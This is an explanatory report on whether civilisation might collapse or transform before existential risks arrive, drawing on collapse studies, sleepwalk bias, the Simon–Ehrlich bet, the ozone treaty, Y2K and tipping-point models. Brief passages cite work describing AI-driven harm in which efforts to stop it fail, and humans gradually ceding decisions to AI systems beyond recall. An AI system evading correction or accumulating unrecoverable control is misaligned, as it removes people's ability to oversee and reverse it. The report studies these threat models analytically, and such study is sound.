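# Could civilisation break down or change state before existential risks arrive? Resilience, adaptation and extreme disruption

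## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An existential risk is a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. A societal collapse is a smaller event with many precedents, in which one society loses much of its population, its organisation, or its ability to feed and protect its people. Philosophers have written much of the literature on existential risk, while archaeologists and historians have written much of the literature on collapse. This report's question falls between these fields: could civilisation break down, or turn into something quite different, before any existential risk materialises, and would the remaining risks then be larger or smaller?

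Accounts of existential risk usually describe a disaster striking a country in working order. Suppose a new and very lethal virus reaches such a country. Virologists identify it within days, the government pays people to stay at home, and lorries keep delivering food. Now suppose the same virus arrives eight years into a civil war. Half the hospitals have closed, nobody collects health statistics, and rival militias hold the roads, so far more people will probably die. Or the country may have changed without failing. Machines run its farms and hospitals and few people need to meet, so the virus spreads slowly, but a single software fault could now stop the food supply everywhere at once.

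### Existential catastrophe and survivable catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls a risk existential if it could bring an early end to intelligent life that began on Earth, or cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He grades risks by scope, from a single person to nearly all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable to crushing, with existential risks at the far end of both scales. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) used a simpler distinction between endurable disasters, which people can recover from or learn to live with, and terminal ones. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts the terminal outcomes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without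 humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form.

Bostrom quotes a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years and the survivors' descendants could live on it during that time. His ranking depends on the surviving one per cent being able to rebuild. If they could not, the 99 per cent war would be much closer to extinction in severity than he supposed.

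A breakdown is a collapse that reaches most of the world, whether or not recovery follows, and is by itself a global catastrophe. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a collapse is existential only if it is both global and irreversible. Bostrom expects people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain what would prevent recovery.

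It is also hard to know whether a loss is permanent. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a worldwide totalitarian takeover that looks certain to last. If "existential catastrophe" covers only events that actually destroy most of the future's value, nobody alive shortly after the takeover can be sure that it qualifies, because the regime might still fall. Greaves leans towards a definition by expected value, under which an event counts if it greatly lowers the value one could reasonably expect of the future. Under this definition, survivors of a worldwide breakdown could judge whether it was existential from the odds of recovery, before knowing whether recovery would happen.

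### Three definitions of collapse

Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, treats collapse as a political process and defines it as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity rises with the inequality of a society's ranks and the variety of its social roles. The society must have held its level of complexity, or been developing towards it, for more than one or two generations, so Tainter excludes the Carolingian Empire, which he considers a failed attempt at empire building. The loss must also take no more than a few decades, and he calls a slower loss weakness or decline.

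*Ecological Collapses of Pre-industrial Societies* (Diamond, 2000) defines collapse as a drastic local fall in population, in political, economic or social complexity, or in both. Discussing his book *Collapse*, Diamond later required that the fall extend "over a considerable area, for an extended time", which excludes the American downturn of 2008 and, in his view, Ireland's loss of population in the famine of 1846–1851. But Ireland's population kept shrinking for decades after the famine, which suggests that whether a fall counts as collapse depends heavily on who judges what is temporary.

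A more recent definition uses neither measure. *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, by Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, defines collapse as a society's loss of the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people, such as water, food and security. *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, a longer treatment by Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024), requires the loss to be pervasive and difficult to reverse, so a three-day power cut after a storm does not count. A government that deliberately starves a minority may still have the capacity to feed it, so that act alone is not evidence of collapse.

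Four alternative histories of an invented river kingdom show the differences. The kingdom has a million people, and its court, corps of officials, grain tax and irrigation canals are all 300 years old.

| What happens to the kingdom | Tainter | Diamond | Steel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within thirty years the court loses its provinces. Ten districts govern themselves, maintain their canals and feed everyone. | Collapse | Collapse | No collapse |
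| The same fragmentation takes two hundred years. | Decline only | Collapse, if the loss is drastic enough | No collapse |
| Over fifty years half the people move to richer land downstream. The court and its offices stay as they were. | No collapse | Collapse | No collapse |
| The canals silt up beyond repair. The court survives and hires more officials to ration grain, but for a generation most people go hungry. | No collapse | No collapse until deaths or departures become drastic | Collapse |

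These verdicts reflect a disagreement about whether complexity and capacity rise and fall together. Tainter assumes that they largely do, since he describes a collapsed society as one whose overarching structure can no longer supply defence, order, public works or food. Steel and colleagues reply with an example from his own later work. In the seventh century the Byzantine Empire slashed its government and reorganised its economy around self-sufficient manors, and Tainter credits this simplification with rejuvenating the empire. By his 1988 definition, however, the empire seems to have collapsed. He could answer that Byzantium never dropped a whole level of complexity, but simplification would still be a poor definition of collapse if it can prevent one. The end of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century was also a political simplification, and few people regret it.

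The basic-needs definition is the most useful for existential risk, because a later hazard will test whether people can still grow food, treat disease and keep the water clean. In this report, collapse therefore means a large and lasting loss of a society's capacity to meet its population's basic needs. This definition is hard to apply to the past. Archaeologists can date a ruined palace or count abandoned houses far more easily than they can show that most people went hungry, and even the classic Maya remain a disputed case for this reason. Counts of past societies that lost complexity or population therefore do not show how many collapsed in the basic-needs sense. The definition also misses some losses that matter for existential risk, since a state could lose control of its missiles while still feeding everyone.

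### Lasting changes of state

In a phase shift, a whole society changes from one self-sustaining state to another and does not change back when the cause goes away. If drought halves the river kingdom's harvest and farming resumes with the rain, the kingdom has suffered a disturbance. It has undergone a phase shift if farming does not resume because the farmers have left, the canals have filled in and nobody will pay to dig them out. Steel and colleagues name several forces that can keep a collapsed society from recovering: nobody has an incentive to bear the cost of rebuilding, the economy that would have paid for it is gone, the population has dispersed, or conflict has become entrenched. A tipping point is the point beyond which a system moves by itself to another state.

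The state that follows a transformation need not be worse than the one before it. *A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse* (Steel, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) counts the industrial revolution, and a transition to renewable energy if it occurs, as transformations that can change a system's identity without collapse. A transformation can also be terrible without being a collapse, as in Ord's permanent dystopia.

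Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 11,000 people on low-lying islands, could collapse or survive in a very different form if the sea makes the islands uninhabitable. If the government dissolves and no other country takes its people in, most of them will lose shelter and medical care, and the society will have collapsed. But if host countries admit them and the government keeps collecting fishing licence fees and providing services to citizens abroad, Tuvalu will have changed almost beyond recognition without collapsing. In 2023 it amended its constitution to declare that it would continue to exist without its territory, though Steel and colleagues note that its claim to the fishing grounds is unclear under international law.

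### Resilience, adaptation and tail disruption

Tainter (2006) complains that writers often use "collapse" and "resiliency" without defining them. Discussions of resilience usually start with the ecologist C. S. Holling, who in 1973 distinguished a system's ability to absorb change and persist from its tendency to return to equilibrium. Steel and colleagues adopt Thorén's similar distinction between returning to an earlier state after a disturbance and maintaining some property throughout it. A society's resilience is its capacity to absorb a shock, adapt, and keep or regain essential functions.

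Resistance is how little a society declines when a shock strikes, and recovery is how far and how fast it returns. An entry on the EA Forum includes both in its definition of civilisational resilience, but a society can be strong in one and weak in the other. Suppose that drought cuts the harvest of an upland district by 20 per cent and that of a delta district by 60 per cent. Both recover steadily, the uplands over ten years and the delta over two. The uplands have greater resistance, but the delta recovers faster. In total, the uplands lose the equivalent of one full harvest (half of 0.2 × 10) and the delta loses only 0.6 of one (half of 0.6 × 2). Yet people in the delta may starve in the worst year, and the uplands will still be short of grain if another drought comes in year five.

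Transformation is a different way of staying resilient, in which a society gives up its old form to keep its essential functions. Good recovery can even hinder transformation. Steel and colleagues observe that fossil fuels help a country rebuild after a storm, but the warming they cause makes the rebuilt economy harder to sustain.

Adaptation is a change in behaviour, institutions or technology that reduces the harm from a given hazard. A sea wall is an adaptation to flooding, but it may also encourage people to settle behind it, so that a breach does more damage. A tail disruption is a rare disruption far larger than the typical one. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a tail disruption among epidemics, but it is barely visible on Bostrom's graph of world population.

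### The possible orders of events

A hazard that strikes a functioning society may kill everyone directly or cause a breakdown from which nobody recovers. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the second route for artificial intelligence, in which harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and recovery fails. They insist on separate evidence for each step, because people might survive and rebuild even after severe disruption.

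Alternatively, the breakdown comes first, from causes that need not be existential, such as a war or a run of failed harvests. People then have fewer means to resist whatever hazard follows. Andy Fitch, introducing an interview with Ord, asked about risk factors of this kind, which would not end humanity but could leave it much more susceptible to other threats. A breakdown could also reduce risk. Bostrom expects most existential risk to come from technologies still to be developed, and people who have lost their laboratories cannot develop them. But that might only postpone the danger. In the pattern he calls recurrent collapse, civilisation recovers to a certain level and falls again, without end.

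A transformation can change which hazards humanity faces. Bostrom points out that humanity has lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with dangers of its own making. A later transformation could remove some of these human-made dangers and introduce others. A transformation could also be the existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people gradually handing important decisions to AI systems until they have no realistic way to take them back, which could happen without an acute disaster at any stage.

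The order of events can be hard to establish even in hindsight. Diamond notes that when a weakened society falls to its neighbours, historians struggle to tell whether the conquest caused the collapse or finished off a society that was already failing. The long argument over Rome and the barbarians is an example.

### Where the three views part

The probability of each order depends on how societies behave under pressure, and there are three main views on this. The first is that societies see danger coming and adapt, so a breakdown before the existential hazards arrive is unlikely. The second is that disruption can move faster than any adaptation, even in a capable society. The third is that resilience wears away slowly, often unnoticed, until a shock that the society would once have survived causes a sudden break.

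Much depends on whether a society has warning. Diamond says past peoples knew their surroundings well and planned carefully, and he lists precautions that worked, such as replanting forests and terracing slopes. But he argues that farmers in the American Southwest could not prepare for severe droughts, because the droughts returned at intervals longer than living memory and the farmers had no writing. When a society does have warning, the dispute is over how much the speed of change matters. If speed is decisive, a change that a society could absorb over a century may break it in a decade, and the total amount of change is a poor guide to the danger.

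The other dispute is over whether surviving a crisis leaves a society better prepared or depletes reserves that it will need again. Tainter holds that solving problems takes steadily more resources and uses up those reserves. In support, he points to societies that survived one crisis and later collapsed in a similar one. Where two shocks really were alike, their size and speed cannot explain the different outcomes, so the explanation must lie in how the society had changed between them.

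## The view that societies see danger coming and adapt

Forecasts of disaster often leave out what people will do to prevent it. Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, calls this error sleepwalk bias, because the forecaster assumes people will walk into the disaster as if asleep. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, and more recent predictions of environmental disaster and resource shortages. Schubert accepts that most of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it, but people often do work hard when pressed.

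He suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) recalls one such forecast, that overpopulation would bring doomsday on that date. Since then, fertility has fallen below replacement level in more than half of all countries.

The other cause is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the forecaster expects to happen, while a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. Some failed prophecies, but not all, look better as warnings. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so he was predicting that the response would fail. A hostile obituary, Reason's *Population Doomster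 and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), quotes this passage and points out that the world's death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023.

### How a forecast can defeat itself

Suppose a dam above a town has an 80 per cent chance of failing within ten years if nobody repairs it, and a 10 per cent chance if the council does. The council will repair it only if its engineer forecasts a risk above 50 per cent. Any single number she announces will be wrong, because a forecast above 50 per cent leads to repairs that cut the risk to 10 per cent, and any other forecast leaves it at 80.

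She can avoid this problem by giving both numbers, 80 per cent without repairs and 10 per cent with them. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, recommends such conditional forecasts. A reader of the essay adds that a single accurate forecast usually exists when the response is gradual. Suppose the council spends more on repairs as the forecast rises, so that the true risk is 80 per cent minus 0.6 times the forecast. A forecast of 50 per cent is then correct, because 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50.

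But an engineer who cares more about the town than about her accuracy has a reason to announce 80 per cent, which would bring the true risk down to 32 per cent. Schubert suspects that many people predict disaster for this reason. A mere warning moves people less, since everyone assumes that somebody will act on it. By the same formula, reassurance raises the risk. If the engineer trusts the council and announces 20 per cent, the true risk will be 68 per cent.

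Schubert concludes that if researchers on existential risk share the bias, they have a reason to worry somewhat less, though other reasons may outweigh it. He adds that they have thought about the subject a great deal and may already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He also opposes cutting back work on existential risk, because the stakes are enormous and the subject is neglected.

One of Schubert's readers cited a much stronger claim by the cartoonist Scott Adams, known as the law of slow-moving disasters, which says that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert did not go that far. He thinks that people sleepwalk into disasters less often than forecasters expect, but his view allows that they could still sometimes do so.

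### How societies adapt

The most automatic kind of adaptation works through prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so builders use less of it, scrap dealers collect more, mining companies open poorer deposits and engineers look for substitutes. None of these people has to foresee the shortage or care about preventing it.

Scarcity can also lead people to invent. In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while farmers can at best add a fixed amount to the food supply in the same time. After a century there would be sixteen times as many people and five times as much food. Hunger and disease would therefore hold the population down unless people had fewer children. (As another of Schubert's readers points out, this was a claim about unlimited growth, which Malthus did not think had to happen.)

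The Danish economist Ester Boserup reversed the argument in 1965. Where land is plentiful, farmers clear a plot, crop it briefly and leave it fallow for many years, since this takes the least work. As the population grows, they shorten the fallow and then have to weed, manure and plough. They may have known these methods for generations but had no reason to use them. England's history fits this account. According to Our World in Data (2025), its farmers now grow about ten times more food on the same land than they did four centuries ago, and average yields worldwide have tripled in six decades. But intensification of this kind can take generations, which is too slow to help people whose harvest fails this year.

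Prices do not restrain people whose pollution harms only strangers, so dangers like this need regulation. Laws often follow a long run of small disasters. *Necessity of Adaptation*, an essay on a personal website, describes how Americans made driving safer through seat belts, air bags, licences and harsh penalties for drunk drivers. Progress was slow even though about 40,000 people died on the roads each year, and the hardest step was making dangerous driving socially unacceptable.

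Bangladesh learned from a few very large disasters. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there, and the country went on to build shelters and recruit thousands of volunteers to spread warnings. Cyclone Sidr, another very powerful storm, killed far fewer people in 2007, though the toll was still several thousand. Archaeological evidence also links repeated shocks to greater resilience.

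### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who believed that human ingenuity would keep resources abundant, challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more, after inflation, in 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less they would pay him. All five prices fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

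The real fall was about 36 per cent, because $1,000 in 1980 was worth nearly $1,600 in 1990 money. Reason gives a fall of more than 50 per cent, apparently by comparing the cheque with the original $1,000.

The bet became a standard story about the power of adaptation, but Simon was lucky in his decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran it for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 bets, and 1980–1990 was among the fifteen worst periods for him. He would also have won most of the 25-year bets they tried. Prices over ten years are a poor measure of scarcity anyway, since cartels, wars, speculation and the business cycle all move them. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, attributes a surge in prices after 2000 largely to China's rapid industrialisation.

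Production figures support Simon better than the bet does. Econlib, an economics website, reports on a comparison of prices from 1900 to 2022 by Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data. The five metals cost roughly what they did in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper each year and 250 times as much nickel. If the mines had been running out, such an increase should have pushed prices up steeply. Kirchner is more cautious, noting that research since the early 2000s has given mixed results and that an index of 42 commodities has risen modestly since 1950, though he still thinks this fits Simon's view better than Ehrlich's.

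Ehrlich never accepted that he had lost the argument. Meadows, an environmental writer, quotes him comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered a second bet, this time on environmental conditions and human health. Simon refused because he thought many of their measures had no direct connection with human welfare. *Care to Wager Again?*, a later two-part appraisal, concluded that Simon would have lost by a wide margin on Ehrlich and Schneider's terms, but that the results largely favoured him on the measures of human welfare he preferred.

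Both results can be true, because people's lives can improve while they damage the natural systems they depend on. This leaves the argument about collapse open. Simon's supporters would say that people will find substitutes for these systems too, whereas Ehrlich would say that the consequences of the damage are still to come.

### The ozone layer and the year 2000

The ozone layer is a clearer success, because governments had to act together against a danger that markets ignored. Scientists have known since the 1970s that industrial chemicals destroy ozone, according to the *Executive Summary* of an international assessment. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Global Issues' *Ozone layer recovery is on track, due to success of Montreal Protocol* (2023) recounts that three British scientists announced the hole over Antarctica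 in May 1985 and that governments adopted a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, two years later. CFC use has fallen by 99 per cent since the treaty took effect in 1989, according to CNN's (2023) report on an expert assessment.

Ozone is recovering slowly, and the assessment projects a return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, but only around 2066 over the Antarctic. A summary from NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, places low confidence in the limited evidence so far of recovery outside the Antarctic. The evidence is better over the Antarctic, where the UN's weather agency, the WMO (2026), reports that the hole lacked 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst in 2025, against an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. Weather causes much of the variation between years, so scientists need long records to follow the recovery. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as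 the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) relays a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to keep these records.

The year-2000 problem had a fixed deadline. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so in 2000 a computer could subtract 60 from 00 and calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. People feared that similar errors would stop banks, power stations and air traffic control. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars, by common estimates, on rewriting or replacing software, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

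People clearly responded to the Y2K bug, but it is harder to know how much disaster they prevented. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy prepared late and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries used software that its suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. Engineers had also set clocks forward on test machines, and some of the machines failed. These tests are good evidence that many faults were real, but not that the faults would have added up to a catastrophe.

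### Deaths from natural disasters

Long-run data on disaster deaths do not rely on a few famous stories. EM-DAT, an international disaster database, records roughly half a million deaths a year from natural disasters in the 1920s and about a tenth of that in recent decades. Because the world's population has about quadrupled since the 1920s, the average person's yearly risk of dying in a natural disaster has fallen even further, from about 250 in a million to about 6 in a million. Better forecasts, stronger buildings, medical care and the means to move food to places where crops have failed brought the risk down.

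These figures are uncertain because a few Chinese droughts and floods account for much of the early total, and historians' estimates of their death tolls differ by millions. Early records also miss many small disasters, so the true decline may be larger. More importantly, an average over one century is weak evidence about rare, extreme disruptions. A single event that killed 100 million people would equal 2,000 years of deaths at the recent rate of about 50,000 a year, and nobody could have estimated its probability from the decline in deaths.

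### Chosen examples and foreseen disasters

A list of averted disasters can't show how often people avert them, because it leaves out the failures. One of Schubert's readers suggested taking a representative sample of predictions and warnings instead, but admitted this would be hard. Kiel and colleagues did something similar for the metals bet and found that the decade it covered was unusual. Adams's own list has a similar weakness. It includes nuclear war, but another reader objected that the Cold War had several very close calls and ended with a Soviet collapse that almost no one expected. Luck may explain the outcome as well as foresight does.

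Defenders can reply that data on crop yields, death rates and disaster deaths cover whole populations over many decades and show large improvements. This is a good answer for food and storms, but it does not apply to existential catastrophe, because people can never consult a record that includes human extinction.

Some disasters also happened in plain view. A reader of Schubert's post lists the crisis of 1914, which lasted more than a month before it became the First World War, and the sinking of the *Titanic*, when the crew had more than two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Others mention dying coral reefs and the draining of the aquifers under the American Great Plains. Schubert answers that such cases show people sleepwalking into disaster, which he never denied. To refute him, a critic would have to show that forecasters expect too much action as often as too little. The reader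 who raised 1914 thinks people did expect too much action then, since they assumed the diplomats would work something out.

These cases are stronger evidence against Adams's law. Adams thinks that slowness protects people by giving them time. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, argues in a report that people seldom act on slow problems even after noticing them, because human brains did not evolve to respond to large, gradual dangers. Slowness can therefore make people feel less urgency even as it gives them more time. The ozone treaty shows that people can still act on a slow threat, although a sudden and frightening discovery helped its negotiators.

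After reading the comments, Schubert added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking likelier. Three concern whether people notice the danger in time:

- It arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- People cannot tell whether it will happen, or cannot easily observe it. He gives the financial crisis of 2008 as an example, and possibly advanced AI.
- They can observe it, but voters care more about immediate concerns, as with climate change.

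The other two concern whether they can act once they have noticed:

- Conflict stands in the way, as in 1914, or each party waits for others to bear the cost.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Schubert guesses that forecasters pay too little attention to these differences, and so predict about the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere when the real amount varies widely. On his view, the remedy for the bias is therefore to estimate the likely response to each risk separately.

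### Threats without feedback

A deeper objection is that adaptation depends on prompt, reliable feedback, which existential threats may not provide. Drivers, farmers and coastal villagers get repeated signals that something is wrong. Such signals are useful if they come early, hurt enough to make people pay for a remedy, and get stronger as the danger grows. People may get no warning of a threat that is both rare and overwhelming, and they cannot learn from it afterwards if it kills everyone.

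Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two rival countries know that an engineered plague could kill most people. One spends 2 per cent of its income on defences, and the other spends the money on factories and weapons. Every year without a plague, the second country pulls further ahead. If plagues were frequent and mild, the first country would benefit from its caution and others would copy it. But if a plague comes only once in two centuries, the cautious country may lose its influence, or vote out its cautious government, long before the plague comes. Practice against familiar dangers may not help either, since a cyclone shelter doesn't protect people from a virus.

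Defenders of this view reply that existential threats often have smaller versions, and that a country can learn from an ordinary pandemic how to track infections and make vaccines quickly. They add that countries can learn from one another's disasters without suffering their own, and that a growing economy can afford more protection even if it spends the same share of its income on it.

The best reply is that knowledge can take the place of experience. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, yet astronomers have found most of the near-Earth asteroids large enough to cause a global disaster, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one and changed its orbit. In 1978 the United States banned most CFC spray cans based on a theory, seven years before anyone announced the ozone hole. In the 1990s, engineers looking for Year 2000 bugs created their own feedback by setting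 clocks forward on machines where a failure would do no harm.

These examples show that societies don't strictly need feedback from real disasters in order to adapt, but all three were favourable cases. Searching for asteroids costs little, and no country gains by ignoring them. CFCs had substitutes that the same chemical companies could sell. Engineers could test for the computer fault on a spare machine, but no comparable test exists for a world war.

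Even a very good record of averting disasters might also not be enough to protect humanity from existential threats. If humanity faced 100 separate existential threats and had a 99 per cent chance of averting each, its chance of averting them all would be about 37 per cent (0.99^100). A 99 per cent success rate would be excellent for ordinary disasters, because people could recover from the one failure and learn from it.

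### When the argument holds

There is good reason to expect societies to adapt when people can see the danger growing and have more time than they need to respond. They also need a remedy they can find and afford, and either a private reason to adopt it, as with scarce copper, or an authority that can make everyone contribute. They must also be able to survive their early mistakes. The slow growth of demand for food and metals met nearly all these conditions. The ozone treaty came closer to failing, since governments took more than a decade to move from the first evidence to a worldwide agreement. They could act that late only because the damage built up gradually and could still be reversed.

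A breakdown caused by familiar pressures, such as scarcity, storms or local crop failures, is therefore less likely than trend lines suggest, because these pressures give people warning and practice. The argument applies much less to a war between great powers or a pathogen that nobody has seen before. It also assumes that the institutions that fund research, enforce rules and keep records will keep working as the danger grows, and that people will have enough time to respond. If ozone loss had gone from first evidence to severe harm in five years, the same scientists and diplomats would probably have been too late.

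## The view that fast disruption can outrun adaptation

People who think fast disruption can outrun adaptation can accept most of the case for adaptation. They can agree that people will notice a danger, choose a remedy and start work on it, but still expect the work to be finished too late.

Suppose a government needs three weeks to agree on and enforce restrictions against an epidemic. If infections double every three weeks, they will have doubled once by the time it acts, but if they double every three days, they will have grown 128-fold (2⁷), even though the officials are equally competent in both cases.

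The worry is that a society that falls behind might settle into a worse condition and stay there, rather than catch up once the disruption stops. This is possible only if the worse condition can sustain itself, so the argument starts with systems that have more than one stable state.

### A system with two stable states

Let x stand for how well a country's institutions work, with positive values for working well and negative values for working badly. Let c stand for outside conditions, such as the climate or the threat of war, with lower values being worse. A simple equation for how x changes over time is

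dx/dt = c + x − x³

The left side is the rate at which x changes, so x rises when the right side is positive and falls when it is negative. The first term on the right represents conditions, which raise x when they are good and lower it when they are bad. The middle term makes success and failure self-reinforcing. For example, where the roads are safe, merchants trade and pay the taxes that keep them safe, but where bandits control the roads, tax revenue disappears. The last term stops either process from continuing for ever. Nobody derived this equation from data about a country. Physicists use one of the same form for magnets, and Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, hope that the same mathematics can help to anticipate social and economic crises.

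When c is zero, the right side is zero if x is −1, 0 or 1, so x can rest at any of these values. If x starts at 0.5, its speed is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, and it rises to 1. If it starts at −0.5, it falls to −1. At 0 it stays put until a push, however slight, sends it towards 1 or −1. The country therefore has two stable states, 1 and −1, with a threshold between them at 0. Hagstrom and Levin compare such a system to a ball in a landscape with two valleys, where the threshold is the top of the hill between them.

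As conditions slowly get worse, c falls. When it reaches −0.3, the upper state has dropped from 1 to 0.79 and the threshold has risen from 0 to 0.34. Institutions work a little less well than before, but they have not collapsed. When c falls below about −0.385 (exactly −2/(3√3)), the upper state and the threshold meet and vanish. The only state left is near −1.15, and x falls to it.

If conditions then improve, the country stays in the lower state even when c returns to −0.3, where institutions had worked fairly well, and then to zero. The lower state vanishes only when c rises above about +0.385, so conditions have to become much better than they were before the trouble began. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and it is why a phase shift does not reverse when its cause goes away.

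Shallow lakes are a standard example. Water plants keep a lake clear by holding down the sediment and limiting algae, but in a murky lake they get too little light to grow. If farm run-off has turned a lake murky, cutting the run-off to its old level may not clear it. Managers may also have to remove sediment or change the food web so that more animals graze on the algae. However, *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder et al., 2026), a review of such changes across many fields, also cites studies in which algae rose and fell with the nutrients over the years, with no sign of a second state.

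Economists have applied the idea to people since the 1950s. A household in a poverty trap is too poor to make the investments that would let it earn more, so it stays poor. The theory seemed to imply that one large gift of assets could push a family, or a whole economy, over the threshold. But according to Krueger and colleagues, randomised trials support specific kinds of help, such as health care, education and savings accounts.

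### Three ways to leave a stable state

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish three routes to tipping. The first is the one just described, in which a slow change removes the stable state. In the second, a random shock throws the system out of a stable state that still exists. With c at zero, a sudden loss of 1.1 takes x from 1 to −0.1, just past the threshold, and x then sinks to −1 although outside conditions have not changed. In the third, called rate-induced tipping, the stable state exists throughout but moves too fast for the system to follow.

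They found all three in a very simple model of the Earth's climate. To produce the third, they moved the settings for how much sunlight the planet reflects from one fixed pair of values to another, at different speeds. At 0.18 per year, the temperature lagged for a while and then recovered, but at 0.19 it never recovered, even though the settings changed by the same amount.

Time also matters on the first route. If c drops suddenly from zero to −0.5, the upper state disappears, but x takes about five units of time to sink from 1 to 0. If conditions return to normal after four units, x climbs back to 1, but if they return after six, it does not. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that a system can survive beyond a critical level if it stays there only briefly compared with its own response time. A society that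 responds slowly may therefore survive a short crisis because the crisis ends before the society breaks down, but it is the worst placed to keep up with a fast and lasting change.

### How speed alone can be fatal

Ashwin and colleagues give an equation in which the speed of change is the only danger:

dx/dt = (x + rt)² − μ

Here t is time and r is the speed of disruption, so rt is the total disruption so far. The positive constant μ limits how fast the system can respond.

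If the disruption has stopped at some level L, the system has a stable resting state at x = −L − √μ. This state exists however large L is, so the system can survive any fixed level of disruption.

While the disruption continues, this resting place keeps moving down at speed r, and x has to follow it. To see whether it can, measure x against the moving conditions by writing y = x + rt. The speed of y is the speed of x plus r, which gives

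dy/dt = y² − μ + r

If y stops changing, the system is keeping pace with the disruption at a constant lag. This requires y² = μ − r. A square cannot be negative, so a stable lag exists only while r is below μ. The same limit follows from the original equation, where the squared term is never negative and x therefore can never fall faster than μ. If the system's resting place falls faster than that, the system cannot keep up.

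With μ = 1, y rests at −1 before any disruption. If r = 0.5, y settles at about −0.71, so the system lags by 0.29 and can do so indefinitely. If r = 1.2, the equation becomes dy/dt = y² + 0.2, which is always positive, so y keeps rising and the system escapes. A total disruption of 10 takes 20 units of time at the slower speed, and the system survives it. At the faster speed, the same disruption would take a little over 8 units, but the system escapes after about 6.

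The escape is slow at first. Starting from −1, y takes about 5.1 units of time to reach 1. A burst of fast change that ends before then does no lasting harm, but after that the system would not come back even if the disruption stopped at once. For 3.8 of those 5.1 units, y moves only from −0.5 to 0.5, and an observer could easily conclude that the worst was over.

A system that is already off balance can only tolerate slower disruption. If an earlier shock has pushed y to 0.6, the critical speed drops from 1 to 0.64 (1 − 0.6²). A disruption with r = 0.7, which an undisturbed system could follow indefinitely, would then cause collapse.

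*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites several studies that found the same pattern in ecosystems, which stayed much the same under a slow change but shifted under a fast one of the same kind. A system that tips in this way does not always settle into a new lasting state. In the equation above, x runs off to infinity, so the equation does not show what happens next. Ashwin and colleagues also describe a system that is thrown far from its only resting state but eventually returns to it. A fast change can therefore cause a breakdown through its speed alone, but a phase shift also requires a second self-sustaining state.

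### Disruption and response in a society

In a society, r would be how fast disruption changes what people need from their institutions, and μ would be the fastest those institutions can change to meet those needs, given the time it takes to notice a problem, agree on a response, find the money and train staff.

Whether a disruption counts as fast therefore depends on what has to respond. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025) makes this point about the climate, where emissions change within decades but large ice sheets respond much more slowly. Parts of a society also respond at different speeds. Traders change their prices within hours, while a new law may take years and training a new generation of doctors takes decades. A response that needs all of them can be no faster than the slowest. A technology such as AI could outpace a country's courts and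 schools even if the country's markets kept up.

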